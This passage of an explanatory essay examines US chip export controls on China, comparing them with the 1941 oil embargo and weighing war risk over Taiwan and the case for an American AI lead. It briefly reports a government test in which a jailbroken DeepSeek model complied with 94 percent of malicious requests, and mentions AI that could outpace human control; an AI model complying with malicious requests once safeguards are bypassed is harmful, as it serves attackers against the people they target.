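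A gap in computing power would decide a war only under much stronger assumptions. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it raised military power very suddenly and undermined a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If AI instead spreads gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, other countries can stay near parity. Both possibilities are forecasts, and much of the disagreement about the chip controls comes from differences over which one people expect.

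### The oil embargo of 1941

Several writers have compared the controls with America's oil embargo on Japan. The investor Ray Dalio said that "chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* supports the controls but makes the same comparison. Ford argues in *Rode to war* that Washington is repeating the mistakes that led to the Pacific War.

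The table compares the two cases. The Japanese figures come from ThePrint, an Indian news site that cites the historian Edward Miller, and from BloombergQuint's *Japan’s Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump’s Huawei Ban*.

| | Japan in 1941 | China since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cut off | Four-fifths of oil and steel | Under 1 percent of spending on chips in 2022, but nearly all of the fastest AI chips |
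| Stock | 18 to 24 months of oil at normal use | 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, and growing |
| Time until shortage | About two years, or less in a larger war | Slower growth from late 2023, with no fall in the total |
| Substitutes | Oil in Southeast Asia, which Japan would have to conquer | Huawei's chips, smuggling, foreign data centres and approved H200s |

The comparison in the first row depends on the baseline. Up to October 2025, Chinese companies legally bought less than a fifth of the Nvidia computing power they would probably have bought without the rules. By that measure, they lost about as large a share as Japan did. But they missed out on growth in computing power, while Japan lost oil that its ships and factories were already using.

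The most important difference is that a stock of chips, unlike a stock of oil, isn't used up. If a fifth of Japan's oil had kept arriving, its reserve would have lasted about 22 to 30 months at normal use, and then most of its fleet would have had to stop.

China also has better substitutes for American chips than Japan had for American oil in 1941. Beijing kept out most of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States had approved for export, whereas Japan's government could not have turned down oil.

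The comparison works better for the politics. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, describes a Japan set on self-reliance, American agencies fighting over how to apply the controls, and governments that misunderstood each other. The oil embargo became total partly because officials never released the frozen Japanese money that would have paid for oil, and President Roosevelt and his secretary of state didn't step in. Something similar could happen with the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres if BIS were slow to decide applications. But even if China lost every rented chip, it would probably regain its total computing power within months.

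### Could a slow decline also lead to war?

Japan attacked about four months after the embargo took hold, when it still had more than a year's oil. ThePrint attributes the decision to fear that the West's power advantage over Japan would only grow. The decline Japan expected therefore mattered more than any shortage it had yet felt. A rival can also foresee its relative decline when the gap in computing power widens from 7:1 to perhaps 37:1 in four years.

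*The Manhattan Trap* applies this reasoning to superintelligence. A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to use force or coercion before that happens. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that some American AI companies want. Taiwan is the obvious place for such a reaction, because Beijing claims the island and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors there.

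An attack would be unlikely to give China those processors. TSMC's factories need machines, parts and software from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and their suppliers would presumably stop serving them. A war could, however, stop the supply to American companies. That would narrow the gap slowly, for the same reason that the chip controls widen it slowly: the five largest American owners would still have about 31 million H100e. If China added only Huawei's 2026 output each year, and nobody retired any chips, catching up would take:

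(31 − 4.6) ÷ 0.88 = 30 years

If Huawei doubled its output every year, as in Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario, China would catch up around the end of 2030. A war would make that growth much harder, since Huawei's suppliers also depend on foreign machines.

Acting early also makes sense only if Beijing expects its overall position to worsen. The missile balance has shifted in China's favour, and its inventory already limits how freely American forces can operate in the western Pacific, according to the USCC. A government that thinks its conventional forces are gaining has a reason to wait, even if it is falling behind in AI.

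Beijing has left about 600,000 H200 chips sitting in Hong Kong, which suggests that it doesn't expect computing power to decide the military balance soon. That expectation could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American company was close to superintelligence.

China's remaining dependence on foreign chips may also discourage a war. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023), a former deputy national security adviser, considers whether the United States and its allies should restrict more chipmaking technology, including older kinds, to prolong that dependence and strengthen deterrence. He also warns of significant costs. China still imports hundreds of billions of dollars of chips a year, nearly all of which the controls don't cover. It would risk losing them in a war, whereas Japan had much less left to lose by December 1941. This deterrent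 weakens as Chinese factories replace those imports.

Military AI could also contribute to a war that nobody chose. PLA units have asked for AI that advises commanders and for systems that make deepfakes (convincing false recordings). Bresnick warns that using the two together could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. More advanced chips would make these systems more capable, but not necessarily more reliable.

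On balance, the gap seems to slightly raise the risk of war over Taiwan. It would raise the risk more if it widened suddenly, or if both governments became convinced that whoever built superintelligence first would win.

### How Beijing has responded

China's actual responses have been economic, such as restricting exports of gallium and germanium, metals whose production it dominates. Gallium is used in the semiconductors of modern military radars, and the South China Morning Post describes the restrictions as a "silent sanction" on America's defence industry. Their effect should also be gradual, since a gallium shortage delays new radars without disabling existing ones.

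China's controls on rare earths, another group of minerals, had a much clearer political effect. Bresnick says they "spooked" the Trump administration into seeking a truce over technology, and sees the administration's looser approach to chip sales as part of that truce. If so, Beijing got more from threatening American manufacturers than it could have by arguing about chips. Bresnick supports strict controls and thinks the United States is giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm by agreeing to the truce.

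Beijing has also restricted foreign technology at home. It told data-centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half their machines from Chinese suppliers. It also told AI companies to use Chinese chips for inference, while officials considered letting them have H200s for advanced research, which would save the best foreign chips for the work that most needs them.

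The export controls are now a subject of negotiation. Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, and before the presidents' May 2026 summit there were reports that limits on computing power might be part of the talks. Bargaining gives China a way to slow the gap's growth without fighting. It also makes the gap harder to predict, because a mineral shortage in American factories could lead Washington to change the chip rules faster than any new evidence about AI would.

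### What would a lead be for?

Anthropic wants the United States to have models 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. It proposes tighter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and foreign data centres, and action against distillation. In its favourable scenario, China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to strengthen their computer defences and set international rules. The company also expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression. That may be true once the lead exists, but a rival might act while the lead is still growing.

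IFP's estimates suggest that the chip controls alone would produce a lag of about 11 months by 2028, slightly short of that target. Stopping distillation completely might extend the lag to 17 or 18 months. Anthropic's plan therefore depends heavily on stopping distillation, and Anthropic would benefit commercially if the plan succeeded.

Anthropic's other argument is about safety. When two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. The company thinks a lead would relieve that pressure. It also cites evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government tested models using a common method of getting around their safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests,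 compared with 8 percent for American models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the argument further in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI increasingly builds its own successors and could advance beyond people's ability to control it. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But in a passage that Zilan Qian quotes, he says the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow by more than that lead. A year or two is much longer than China's current lag, which explains why Amodei wants a larger lead before any slowdown.

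Other researchers think the United States can already divert some computing power to safety and security without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor can do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could then match the competitor's pace with only part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. But Parrack adds that the lead matters little if China can steal the models, and that American companies are not yet secure enough to stop a determined government from doing so.

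ChinaTalk gives another reason why slowing down might reduce the American lead less than people fear. Chinese companies learn from each new American model, so if American companies held their models back for six more months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six more months to copy them. The argument holds only as far as Chinese progress comes from copying. If copying accounts for just a few months of that progress, a long American delay would use up much of the lead.

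President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Beijing also rejected the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). China's suspicion is understandable, since under the plan it would accept a larger American lead in exchange for safer AI.

Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that any lead over China would be enough to make the United States comfortable with slowing down. Several people in Washington told Qian that tighter controls would help, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how large a lead the country would need. Tests had shown Chinese models behind American ones for at least a year, yet Americans kept saying that China was catching up.

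According to Qian, people switch to a different measure whenever comparing the AI models themselves is reassuring. For example, they point to China's electricity, which can't make up for missing chips, or to its researchers, although 87 of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. They then treat each worry as a reason to get further ahead before regulating.

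This is a strong objection to using the lead as a condition for slowing down, though it doesn't show that a lead is useless. Supporters could answer it by saying how large the lead must be before they would begin to slow down. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is the closest to such a threshold, but in the company's favourable scenario the lead is still growing when it reaches that size.
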